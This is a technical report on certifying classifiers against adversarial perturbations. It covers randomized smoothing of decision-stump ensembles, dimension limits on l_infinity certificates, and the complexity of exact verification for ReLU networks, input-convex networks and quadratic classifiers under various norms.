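The l_1 formula has a short proof. Uniform noise spreads the copies over a box with sides of length 2λ. Changing the input by δ moves the box, and at most ‖δ‖_1/(2λ) of the old box lies outside the new one. In the worst case, the base classifier is right on all of that share and wrong on everything the new box adds, which lowers p by at most ‖δ‖_1/(2λ). So p stays above 1/2 if ‖δ‖_1 < 2λ(p − 1/2). For normal noise, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, and an attack of l_2 size r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by r/σ.

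The best noise shape depends on the norm. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that box-shaped noise works best against l_1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise certified 59% of images at an l_1 radius of 1, compared with 39% for the Laplace noise used in earlier work.

For a large neural network, the verifier has to estimate p. It typically draws 100,000 noisy copies of the input and computes a lower confidence limit that exceeds p with probability at most 0.001, so the certificate is probabilistic. The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the right label, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the l_2 radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

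### Computing the probability exactly for stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) computes p without sampling. It groups the stumps by feature, as the exact l_infinity verifier does, so that each group's output depends on one noisy feature. Because the noise is independent across features, the groups' outputs are independent random variables, and a dynamic programme can combine them one feature at a time.

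For example, in the two-stump ensemble from the start of the report, each stump returns +1 when its feature is below 0.8 and −0.5 otherwise. The input is (0, 0) and the correct label is +1. With uniform noise between −2 and 2, each noisy feature is at least 0.8 with probability 1.2/4 = 0.3.

| Features combined | Possible scores and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| none | 0 (1) |
| 1 | 1 (0.7), −0.5 (0.3) |
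| 1 and 2 | 2 (0.49), 0.5 (0.42), −1 (0.09) |

A score of 0.5 can arise in two ways, each with probability 0.21, and the table stores only their sum, 0.42. The score is positive with probability 0.91, so the certified l_1 radius is 4 × 0.41 = 1.64. With normal noise and σ = 1, each feature reaches 0.8 with probability 0.212, so the score is positive with probability 0.955 and the certified l_2 radius is 1.70.

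The table stays small only if many combinations give the same total. With arbitrary leaf values, their totals may all differ, so the number of totals can grow exponentially with the number of stumps. Horváth and colleagues scale the leaf values to lie between 0 and 1 and round them to a grid, usually of 100 steps, so 500 stumps have at most 50,001 possible totals. The result is exact for the rounded ensemble, which is the one they smooth. Certifying an ensemble of more than 500 stumps on about 2,000 images of the digit 2 or 6 took 1.2 seconds in total.

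A feature with m stumps has m + 1 intervals, but the proof in the paper's appendix sums over only m. Code that left out an interval would lose some of the probability. Because the method computes p for label 1 as one minus the probability of label 0, p could then be too high and the certificate could be false. Checking that every row of the table sums to 1 catches this error. Floating-point arithmetic can also round a p very close to 1 to exactly 1, which makes the l_2 radius infinite. Working with the probability of the wrong label avoids this.

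### Where the shared budget enters

This computation uses the table to sum the noise outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It uses the budget only at the end, in the formula that converts p into R. That formula holds for every base classifier with the same p, so it covers every attack within the radius. The verifier therefore does not need to search for an attack, which would mean dividing the budget among the features and choosing which thresholds to cross.

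Rounding the leaf values also helps make certification fast. For arbitrary leaf values, computing p can require counting the solutions of a knapsack problem, which is also hard. Once the values are on a grid, the earlier table indexed by loss, which is about as wide as this one, can certify the original ensemble under l_1 or l_2. Rounded stumps can therefore be certified quickly without smoothing, but smoothing also changes the classifier, often into one that is harder to attack.

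In the two-stump example, the change (0.8, 0.8) defeats the original ensemble, even though its l_1 size of 1.6 and l_2 size of 1.13 are below the certified radii of 1.64 and 1.70. The certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier and don't make the original ensemble harder to attack. A user who relies on them has to deploy the smoothed classifier and compute its output distribution for every prediction.

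The certified radius is also only a lower bound on the size of the nearest successful attack. For the two smoothed classifiers, those attacks have an l_1 size of 3.26 and an l_2 size of 1.90. The formula gives smaller radii because it must allow for the worst base classifier with the same p. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that the l_2 formula is exact for linear base classifiers but not necessarily for others. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) narrows the gap between certified and measured robustness by also using a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change near the input.

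### Choosing the noise and training for it

More noise can increase the certified radius even as it makes the classifier less useful. In the four-threshold example, the original ensemble withstands every l_1 attack smaller than 1.10. Smoothing it with uniform noise gives these certificates:

| λ | p | Certified l_1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 1.20 |
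| 10 | 0.605 | 2.10 |

With λ = 10, the noise hides most of the difference between inputs. The smoothed ensemble labels even the input (1, 1, 1, 1) as +1, although the original ensemble gives it a score of −9.5. A large certified radius is therefore of little use unless the smoothed ensemble is also accurate on ordinary inputs.

Horváth and colleagues account for the noise when training the stumps. Each training example counts towards both leaves of a stump, weighted by the probability that noise puts it on that leaf's side of the threshold. They choose the threshold that best separates the labels under this weighting, and set each leaf to the weighted share of positive examples. On the breast-cancer data with σ = 1, the smoothed classifier trained this way had 100% accuracy, compared with 26.3% when the stumps were trained on clean data and then smoothed.

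Wide uniform noise also removes the all-or-nothing jumps that make l_p verification hard. If a pixel has value x and a stump has threshold b within λ of x, the noisy pixel exceeds b with probability (x + λ − b)/(2λ). This probability rises linearly with x, with a slope of 1/8 for λ = 4, the value used for the image datasets. At high noise levels, some trained thresholds lie outside the data range, so without noise those stumps would give the same output for every valid pixel.

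### How the smoothed stumps compare with worst-case training

Horváth and colleagues compared their results with those Wang and colleagues reported for l_p training. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and certified accuracy is 100% minus the verified error.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Certified, l_p training | Certified, smoothed | Certified, smoothed and boosted | Ordinary, l_p training | Ordinary, smoothed and boosted |
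|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | l_1, 1.0 | 64.2 | 81.0 | 83.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Diabetes | l_1, 0.05 | 68.2 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | l_1, 0.5 | 67.8 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | l_1, 1.0 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 98.1 | 95.5 | 99.3 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_1, 1.0 | 66.5 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 96.6 |
| Breast cancer | l_2, 0.7 | 60.6 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
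| Diabetes | l_2, 0.05 | not reported | 68.2 | 71.4 | not reported | 79.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | l_2, 0.4 | 51.5 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 91.0 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | l_2, 0.8 | 63.4 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 99.2 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_2, 0.8 | 23.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 86.3 | 96.3 |

Smoothing certified more inputs in every available comparison, and ordinary accuracy usually rose too. The certified share rose most on MNIST 2 vs. 6 under l_2, from 23.0% to 89.6%. On diabetes, it rose by only 3.9 points for the boosted version, or about six of the 154 test inputs.

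Horváth and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger certificates. That can't explain the l_1 results, because the older l_1 figures come from an exact verifier and so reflect real attacks on the older models. The new classifiers are themselves more robust at these radii, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from the effects of training or ensemble size. The older ensembles had 20 or 40 stumps, while the smoothed one for MNIST 2 vs. 6 had more than 500. On the image datasets, the boosted version combines 20 smoothed ensembles by weighted vote and certifies a radius if ensembles with more than half of the total weight are certified at that radius.

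Exact computation by itself also increased the average certified l_2 radius on MNIST 1 vs. 5 by 33.1% compared with using 100,000 samples per image. At higher noise levels, Horváth and colleagues certified 87.3% of these images at an l_1 radius of 4, enough to turn four black pixels white.

The method can also combine an l_1 or l_2 budget for numerical features with an l_0 limit on categorical ones. It adds no noise to the categorical features. It finds the worst categorical change by sorting, as the l_0 verifier for stumps does, then shifts the output distribution by the resulting loss before reading off p. On the Adult census data, a model with only numerical features had a certified accuracy of 42.4% at an l_2 radius of 0.5, averaged over the two classes. Adding categorical features raised this to 68.1%, or to 53.9% if the attacker could also change one of them.

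The method generally does not apply to ensembles of deeper trees. Two trees that test the same feature receive the same noise on it, so their outputs are not independent and cannot be combined one by one in the table.

### Why l_infinity becomes the difficult norm

In d dimensions, the corners of an l_infinity box of radius ε are at l_2 distance ε√d from its centre, so an l_2 radius of R guarantees an l_infinity radius of only R/√d. For images with 784 pixels, √d is 28, so an l_2 radius of 0.8 guarantees an l_infinity radius of 0.029. An l_1 radius is divided by d instead, so an l_1 radius of 1 guarantees an l_infinity radius of 0.0013.

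The exact l_infinity verifier for ordinary stumps easily handled ε = 0.3 on such images. Certifying the same box with smoothing's l_2 formula would require an l_2 radius of 8.4. That radius is 33.6 standard deviations at σ = 0.25, the value used for the image datasets, so p would have to be extremely close to 1.

Smoothing therefore makes l_infinity the harder norm, reversing the earlier order. The obstacle is now the small guaranteed radius, which more computing time does not enlarge.

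Three papers from 2020 showed that a better choice of noise cannot fix this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument, which uses a base classifier that adds up all d features and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each feature gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√d. An l_infinity attacker who raises every feature by ε raises the sum by εd, which equals this standard deviation when ε = σ/√d. A certificate that must hold for every base classifier therefore cannot have an l_infinity radius much larger than σ/√d.

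Kumar and colleagues consider symmetric noise drawn independently from the same continuous distribution for each feature. They prove that when the norm's p is greater than 2, the largest certifiable l_p radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) if σ and the label probabilities stay fixed. Normal noise achieves this rate. Uniform noise in a box does worse, with a limit proportional to 1/d under l_infinity.

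*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick et al., 2020) allows any noise distribution, including noise correlated between features. It requires a guarantee at radius ε for every base classifier whenever the top two labels' probabilities differ by more than a set gap. Under l_infinity, the noise variance must then grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the features.

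Their explicit constant shows that the bound's effect depends on image size. If the gap is 0.5 and the attacker may change each colour value by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a 224 by 224 image with three colours needs root-mean-square noise of at least 155, which would obscure most of the picture. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, the minimum is only 22, so the bound does not rule out useful smoothing at that size.

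The result of Yang and colleagues is the most general because it also lets the noise distribution vary from input to input. It requires two conditions. First, whenever a base classifier's probability for a label is at least 1/2 + s, that probability must stay at or above 1/2 throughout a ball of radius ε. Second, for any two inputs at least one unit apart, there must be a base classifier whose smoothed probability for some label differs between them by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise, the noise has made the inputs almost indistinguishable. If s is small enough relative to that amount, ε is at most of order 1/√d under l_infinity, where d is the dimension. Under l_1 and l_2, the limit is a constant that does not depend on d.

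All three results concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same label probabilities. A verifier for stumps has much more information than those probabilities. If each feature has only one stump, as in the ensembles that Horváth and colleagues trained without boosting, moving the feature in one direction never raises the probability of the correct label. The worst point in an l_infinity box is then a known corner, and running the table once at that corner gives an exact answer for the smoothed classifier. In the two-stump example with λ = 2, this certifies every l_infinity radius below 1.63, while converting the l_1 radius gives only 0.82. The barrier therefore applies to certificates based on p alone, not to every possible certificate for smoothed stumps.

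### What later work has changed

Some later methods also use more information than p. Li and colleagues measure how often the base classifier is right under a second noise distribution, which in their main theorem is the original noise cut off beyond a certain length. They assume the base classifier makes no mistakes when the noise is shorter than this cutoff, and that a fixed share of normal noise is that short. For large enough d, the certified l_2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d, which gives a constant l_infinity radius of 0.02σ.

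This avoids the barrier in theory, but the constant is small. The guarantee exceeds 1.28σ, the ordinary l_2 radius at p = 0.9, only when there are more than about 4,100 features. Li and colleagues also found that sampling error quickly suppressed the growth with d, although their certified radii were still larger than those computed from p alone. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) obtains the same √d growth for another family of noise, again under an assumption about where the base classifier is correct.

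Varying the noise level between inputs has not helped in the same way. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that varying the noise never gives a larger radius than constant noise if the verifier allows for the worst base classifier.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the l_2 radius, equal to 5/√d times a length that contains a given share of the noise. For normal noise with a fixed σ on each feature, that length grows roughly as σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ as the dimension d grows. The 1/√d factor makes the l_2 radius shrink only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as features are added.

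Ordinary smoothing still gives small certified radii for l_infinity. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports such radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and attributes their size to theoretical limits.

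## Whether l_p is also harder for neural networks and quadratic classifiers

Outside tree models, a shared budget does not generally make verification harder than a box does. Exact verification of ReLU networks, the most studied kind of neural network in this field, is NP-hard under both. The order reverses for quadratic classifiers, which have a polynomial-time verifier under an l_2 budget but not under the l_infinity box unless P equals NP. Verification under the box is easy for stump ensembles because each stump uses only one feature. Most other models lose that advantage because they combine features before applying any nonlinear operation.

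### ReLU networks are hard under every norm

Each neuron in a hidden layer of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU function, which maps z to max(0, z). The network's score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values plus a constant.

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of these networks is NP-complete when each input can vary within a range, as under l_infinity. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems based on the same idea, which encode 3-SAT formulas in networks with one hidden layer. With a small change, that construction shows that verification is hard for every norm.

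Use one feature for each of v variables, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". For each of the formula's c clauses, one neuron computes max(0, 1 − s), where s adds x_i for every plain variable in the clause and 1 − x_i for every negated one. On true-or-false inputs, the neuron returns 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Four more neurons per variable measure how far x_i is from the nearer of 0 and 1. The score is

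F(x) = (sum of the clause neurons) + c × (sum of the distances) − 1/2.

The score is −1/2 at any assignment that makes every clause true. If no such assignment exists, the score is at least 1/2 everywhere. Rounding each x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1 raises each clause neuron by at most the sum of the distances, and the second term adds at least c times that sum to the score at x, which is enough to offset the increases. The score at x is therefore no lower than at the rounded point, where at least one clause is false.

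With the input at 0 and the correct label +1, an attack exists exactly when the formula has a solution, provided that the ball contains every assignment. The ball contains them all with ε = 1 under l_infinity, ε = v under l_p for finite p ≥ 1, and v allowed changes under l_0. For p below 1, ε has to be larger than v. As with deeper trees, accepting a looser radius does not make the problem easier.

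Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, with no limit on depth, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a single input feature has a positive output anywhere. With one feature, all l_p balls of a given radius with p above zero are the same interval, so the hardness does not depend on the norm.

### What one layer does to the box

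Suppose a network has two input features, and the input (0, 0) can be perturbed by up to ε = 1. One neuron computes z_1 = x_1 + x_2 and the other z_2 = x_1 − x_2. The sum z_1 + z_2 equals 2x_1, so its largest value is 2 under both l_infinity and l_2.

A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately gets a higher number. Under l_infinity, each neuron can reach 2, so the bound on the sum is 4. Under l_2, each can reach √2, so the bound is about 2.83. The attacker can't reach the l_infinity bound of 4, because z_1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and z_2 only at (1, −1).

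In terms of z_1 and z_2, the l_infinity box becomes an l_1 ball of radius 2, because an attacker can reach exactly the pairs with |z_1| + |z_2| ≤ 2. If z_1 is 2, for example, z_2 must be 0. The original l_1 ball becomes a box, because |x_1| + |x_2| ≤ 1 means the same as |z_1| ≤ 1 and |z_2| ≤ 1. Separate bounds under l_1 therefore add up to exactly 2, the true maximum. For any score that is a sum of one function of z_1 and one of z_2, the l_1 ball has the advantage that the l_infinity box has for stumps.

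This swap works only in two dimensions. With d ≥ 3 features, no linear map turns an l_1 ball into a box, because the ball has 2d corners and the box has 2^d. But a layer that mixes features still turns the box into a shape that isn't a box, so the split by feature is no longer exact.

### How bound propagation uses the norm

Practical verifiers for large networks compute lower bounds on the score. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron and passes only the ranges to the next layer. CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, keeps more information. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines that are valid over the neuron's range. It then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the bound is a linear function of the input perturbation:

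F(x + δ) ≥ a·δ + b for every δ in the ball.

By the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers, the lowest value of the right-hand side is b − ε‖a‖_q. The method computes the range of every hidden neuron in the same way. Switching from l_infinity to l_2 replaces ‖a‖_1 with ‖a‖_2, which takes practically no extra computation.

Suppose the network above has the score 3.5 − max(0, z_1) − max(0, z_2). If a neuron's input z ranges from −u to u, the line z/2 + u/2 lies on or above its ReLU. Replacing both ReLUs with this line shows that the score is at least 3.5 − (z_1 + z_2)/2 − u. This bound equals 3.5 − x_1 − u, which is never below 2.5 − u.

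| Limit | Range of each neuron | Interval bound | Bound from straight lines | True worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | −2 to 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| l_2 | −1.41 to 1.41 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| l_1 | −1 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Interval bounds fail to certify the box because they treat the two neurons as independent, even though both depend on the same x_1. Linear bounds preserve this shared dependence, so x_2 cancels, but they still approximate the corner of each ReLU with straight lines.

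The interval column is for a verifier that uses the dual norm for the first layer. An interval method that starts from the range of each feature separately would return −0.5 in all three rows, because that range is −ε to ε under every norm and doesn't reflect the budget the features share. The bounds are much looser on images. A neuron that adds up 784 pixels with weights of +1 or −1 can move by at most ε under l_1 and 28ε under l_2, but this method gives a bound of 784ε in both cases.

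When the bound is too loose, a verifier can branch by considering z_1 ≥ 0 and z_1 < 0 separately. The ReLU is linear in each case. Splitting both neurons of the example gives four cases and the exact answer, 1.5. With n undecided neurons there can be 2^n cases. CROWN's main successor, α,β-CROWN, reduces the number it has to examine by first tuning the lines with gradient ascent (the α part) and then using the branching constraints when it computes the bound (the β part). As a rough indication of how much branching helps, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties on the main track of the 2026 competition, while a deliberately simple tool that used CROWN and the α step without branching proved 544.

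Verifiers can also branch on the input, where the box has a practical advantage. Cutting a box in half gives two smaller boxes, so the verifier can run the same code on each. Half of an l_2 ball is not a ball, so the verifier has to either keep the budget as an extra constraint or accept a looser bound.

### What exact solvers have to add for each norm

A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU network exactly. For a neuron whose weighted sum z lies between l and u, the program adds a variable t that is 0 or 1 and forces the output a to equal max(0, z) with four linear constraints: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ut and a ≤ z − l(1 − t). If l is positive or u is negative, z never changes sign, so t is unnecessary.

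The solver then minimises the distance to an input with another label. Tjeng and colleagues give the formulation for three norms in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017).

| Norm | Extra variables for d features | What the solver minimises |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | d, one above each absolute change | their sum, which is linear |
| l_infinity | 1, above every absolute change | that variable, which is linear |
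| l_2 | none | the sum of squared changes, which is quadratic |

The l_1 and l_infinity norms need only a linear solver, but l_2 needs one that handles quadratic objectives. In the program for tree ensembles, l_2 was as simple as l_1 because the squared distances were constants. In a neural network, the feature is a continuous variable, so its square stays in the program.

Running time depends on more than the formulation. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports that exact solving is practical only because presolvers simplify the program enough before the search starts, and that presolvers are effective only for l_infinity. The paper therefore uses the exact method only for l_infinity. For other norms, it uses a looser bound that works for every l_p norm, so its verified errors for l_1 and l_2 are less precise.

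A likely reason is that presolvers tighten the range of one variable at a time. An l_infinity limit of 8/255 gives every pixel a narrow range, while an l_1 limit of 4 on pixels between 0 and 1 restricts only the total change across pixels and leaves each pixel its full range. At equal ε, though, the l_p ball is smaller than the l_infinity ball, which can help the solver. If the neuron z_1 in the example had a bias of 1.5, its range would be −0.5 to 3.5 under l_infinity and 0.09 to 2.91 under l_2, so only the l_infinity program would need a 0-1 variable for it.

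The same paper finds that training a model for provable robustness under one norm does not generally make it provably robust under another, even when the model seems to resist attacks under both. A certificate for an l_1 threat therefore usually needs l_1 training as well as an l_1 verifier, as it did for stumps.

### Which norms the tools and benchmarks cover

The yearly VNN-COMP competition is the main test of neural-network verifiers, but it provides almost no evidence about l_1 or l_2. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. When Ladner and colleagues name a perturbation norm, it is always l_infinity, with limits such as 1/255 for vision transformers and 2/255 and 8/255 for image classifiers trained to be certifiable.

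Most of the other benchmarks give each input its own range, which also makes a box. Among the few exceptions, one uses rings around the equilibrium of a control system, and another uses a ball, with no norm stated, in the space of a model that generates distorted digits. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of some benchmarks.

The 2025 edition followed the same pattern. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) names l_infinity for the vision transformers, the traffic signs and the large VGGNet-16 image classifier, and describes boxes for the sentence classifiers. Some VGGNet-16 problems perturb a single pixel, but the benchmark picks that pixel in advance, so the permitted set is a box with only a few sides longer than zero. This differs from an l_0 attack, where the attacker could choose any pixel.

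The file format was part of the obstacle. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for stating properties, could not express linear arithmetic constraints such as an l_1 budget. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express both these and nonlinear constraints such as an l_2 budget. Every benchmark in the main track now comes in this version, but none of the described ones uses it for a shared budget.

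The competition entries do not list the norms each tool supports, so users have to infer this from the method. The bounds in α,β-CROWN come from CROWN, whose derivation covers l_p balls. CORA and PyRAT represent sets of values as zonotopes, which are boxes transformed by a linear map. An l_infinity ball is a zonotope, but an l_1 ball is not one in three or more dimensions, and an l_2 ball is not one in two or more. These tools therefore have to enclose such balls in a larger zonotope. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which allow linear constraints and can therefore represent an l_1 ball exactly, but not an l_2 ball.

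A verifier that accepts only boxes can still produce an l_1 certificate if the user encodes the l_1 budget in the network. Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), a few extra neurons can compute Σ|δ_j| as a second output. The user then gives the verifier the box |δ_j| ≤ ε and asks it to find an input that changes the label while keeping the second output at or below ε. If a complete verifier proves that no such input exists, that proof is an exact l_1 certificate. Two of the competition's benchmarks already use this trick for other constraints that could not be expressed in the older format.

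Even under l_infinity, exact verification remains slow. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided. The test used six image classifiers trained for certification, with 10,000 problems each. For the worst model, 14.33% of the problems were undecided.

### Which depths and norms the recent theorems cover

Froese and colleagues ask whether verification gets easier when the number of input features, d, is small. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time equal to some function of d, possibly a very large one, times a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. W[1]-hard problems almost certainly have no such algorithm, and W[2], W[3] and so on are classes believed to be harder still.

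Several of their theorems concern the Lipschitz constant L_p, the largest ratio of a change in output to the l_p size of the change in input. At an input with margin m, it gives a certified radius of m/L_p, meaning that no smaller perturbation can change the label. For a ReLU network, L_p is the largest dual norm of the gradient in any region where the network is linear. In the two-neuron example, L_p is 2 under l_1, l_2 and l_infinity, so the certified radius is 3.5/2 = 1.75, which happens to be exact. Usually the certified radius is smaller than the exact one, because the steepest region may be far from the input.

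The table counts hidden layers. Froese and colleagues also count the output layer, so their "2-layer" network has one hidden layer.

| Problem | Norms | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output positive anywhere? | no norm involved | h ≥ 1 | NP-hard, and W[h]-hard in the number of features |
| The same with one feature | no norm involved | unlimited | NP-hard |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | every p above 0, and l_infinity | h ≥ 1 | NP-hard, and W[h]-hard in the number of features |
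| Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor | every p above 0, and l_infinity | h + 1, with h ≥ 1 | NP-hard, and W[h]-hard in the number of features |
| Exact Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network | l_1 | any number | polynomial |
| Exact Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network | l_infinity | any number | 2^d times a polynomial |

Earlier proofs covered only some of these cases. In 2018, Virmaux and Scaman showed that computing the exact constant is hard for l_2 and one hidden layer. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis showed that approximating it is hard for l_1 and l_infinity with two hidden layers.

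The question in the first row is closely linked to verification for networks without biases, and the theorem holds even for these. Halving the input of such a network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every ball around the origin, however small and whatever the norm. The output at the origin is 0, so a proper verification problem also needs a small offset, which the reduction can supply. The hardness in the number of features then applies to every l_p ball.

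Listing all the linear regions of a network with d inputs and h layers of n neurons takes time of order n^(hd). Solving one linear program per region then gives an exact answer under l_infinity or l_1, while under l_2 each region gives a convex problem instead. Froese and colleagues show that no algorithm can be essentially faster in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT needs exponential time. For a standard aircraft collision avoidance benchmark with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, n^(hd) is about 10^51, yet the original verification runs took between seconds and days, apart from some that never finished.

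### Convex networks, where l_1 is the easy norm

The last two rows of the table point to a class of networks for which l_1 is easier than l_infinity. A network is input-convex if all its weights after the first layer are zero or positive. Its output f is then a convex function of the input. Suppose the score is m − f(x), so the attacker has to raise f. (Lowering a convex function over a ball is an ordinary convex problem, and easy for every p ≥ 1.)

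A convex function reaches its maximum over an l_1 ball at one of the ball's corners. The ball has only 2d corners, and each changes a single feature by ε. A complete verifier evaluates the network at these 2d points and takes the worst score. In the two-neuron example, the four corners lower the score by 2, 0, 1 and 1, so the worst score is 1.5. For p below 1, the same corners are enough, because the l_p ball lies inside the l_1 ball and contains its corners.

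The l_infinity box has 2^d corners, and there is no general shortcut for searching them. The proof uses maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Give each vertex a feature and let f be the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges, which takes two ReLU neurons per edge. Over the box from −1 to 1, the maximum lies at a corner, where each feature is 1 or −1 and each edge between the groups adds 2, so the maximum is twice the size of the largest cut. Over the l_1 ball with ε = 1, the maximum is just the largest number of edges at any one vertex.

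The problem is also hard for norms between these two. Froese and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Shenmaier that covers every p above 1, including l_infinity, for convex networks with one hidden layer. They also report that several groups showed in 2026 that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of features for rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. Under l_infinity, by contrast, the time is 2^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of features, so ten features need 1,024 linear programs. With few features, l_infinity is therefore easier than l_2 for these networks, though still harder than l_1.

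### Quadratic classifiers, where l_2 is the easy norm

A quadratic classifier has the score F(x) = c + Σ b_i x_i + Σ a_ij x_i x_j, where the coefficients a_ij form a symmetric matrix A. Shifting the coordinates moves any input to the origin and leaves the score quadratic, so considering attacks on the origin is enough.

Without the linear term, the score can be written with no mixed products. The symmetric matrix of the quadratic part has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and in coordinates y_i along them the score is c + Σ μ_i y_i², where the μ_i are the eigenvalues. Rotating the coordinates leaves the l_2 ball unchanged, so the budget is Σ y_i² ≤ ε². Each unit of squared movement in direction i changes the score by μ_i, however much of the budget the attacker has already used. If the lowest eigenvalue μ is negative, the best attack therefore puts the whole budget into its direction, and the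 worst score is c + ε²μ. As in the fractional knapsack, the greedy choice is optimal because partial gains are possible.

When the quadratic score has a linear term, the verifier can use the penalty bound from the section on stumps, with the penalty λ(Σ δ_i² − ε²). For a quadratic score and an l_2 ball, the bound at the best λ always equals the exact worst score, which is not guaranteed for stumps. A search over λ therefore finds the worst score to any required precision in polynomial time. In optimisation this is called the trust-region problem, after algorithms that use a quadratic approximation only within the distance where it is trusted.

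A box needs a separate constraint δ_i² ≤ ε² for every feature, and so a separate price for each. Even the best set of prices can then fall short. Take F(x) = 1.25 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3 with ε = 1:

| Limit | Computation | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 | exact, with lowest eigenvalue −0.5 | 0.75 |
| l_infinity | exact, for example at (1, −1, 0) | 0.25 |
| l_infinity | best price for each feature | −0.25 |

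The input is robust under both norms, but the price method cannot certify it for the box.

A reduction from maximum cut shows that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in one method. The maximum cut problem is to decide whether a graph's vertices can be split into two groups with at least k edges between them. For a graph with e edges, let each vertex i have a feature x_i, and let the score be the sum of x_i x_j over all edges, plus 2k − 1 − e. No feature is multiplied by itself, so the score is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, and its minimum over the box from −1 to 1 lies at a corner. Each corner splits the vertices into two groups by sign, so an edge between the groups contributes −1 and any other edge contributes 1. If s edges run between the groups, the score is 2k − 1 − 2s, which is negative exactly when s is at least k. Some split always has at least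 half the edges between its groups, so the answer is only in doubt for larger values of k, and for those the score at the origin is positive. A polynomial-time verifier that decides whether the score can become negative within the box would therefore solve maximum cut in polynomial time.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, derive the hardness from the more general problem of maximising any quadratic without square terms over the corners of the box. They also show how close a polynomial-time method can get. Their algorithm replaces each number δ_i with a vector of length at most ε, and each product of two numbers with the dot product of their vectors. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which solvers handle in polynomial time. Any real attack is also a solution of the relaxed problem, so if the relaxed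 worst score is positive, the input is robust. In the example, the relaxed worst case is three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, which gives −0.25, the same value as the prices give.

If the relaxed score is negative, the algorithm projects the vectors onto a random direction to get ordinary numbers. With high probability after a few tries, this gives a real attack that changes no feature by more than Cε√(log d), for some constant C. So the algorithm either certifies radius ε or finds an attack at a radius C√(log d) times as large. For 784 features, √(log d) is about 2.6. Awasthi and colleagues argue that a much smaller factor is unlikely, because it would improve on the best known approximation for the underlying problem. Quadratic classifiers under l_infinity thus lie between stumps under l_1, where any slightly larger radius is enough for this kind of guarantee, and ReLU networks, where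 no factor is enough.

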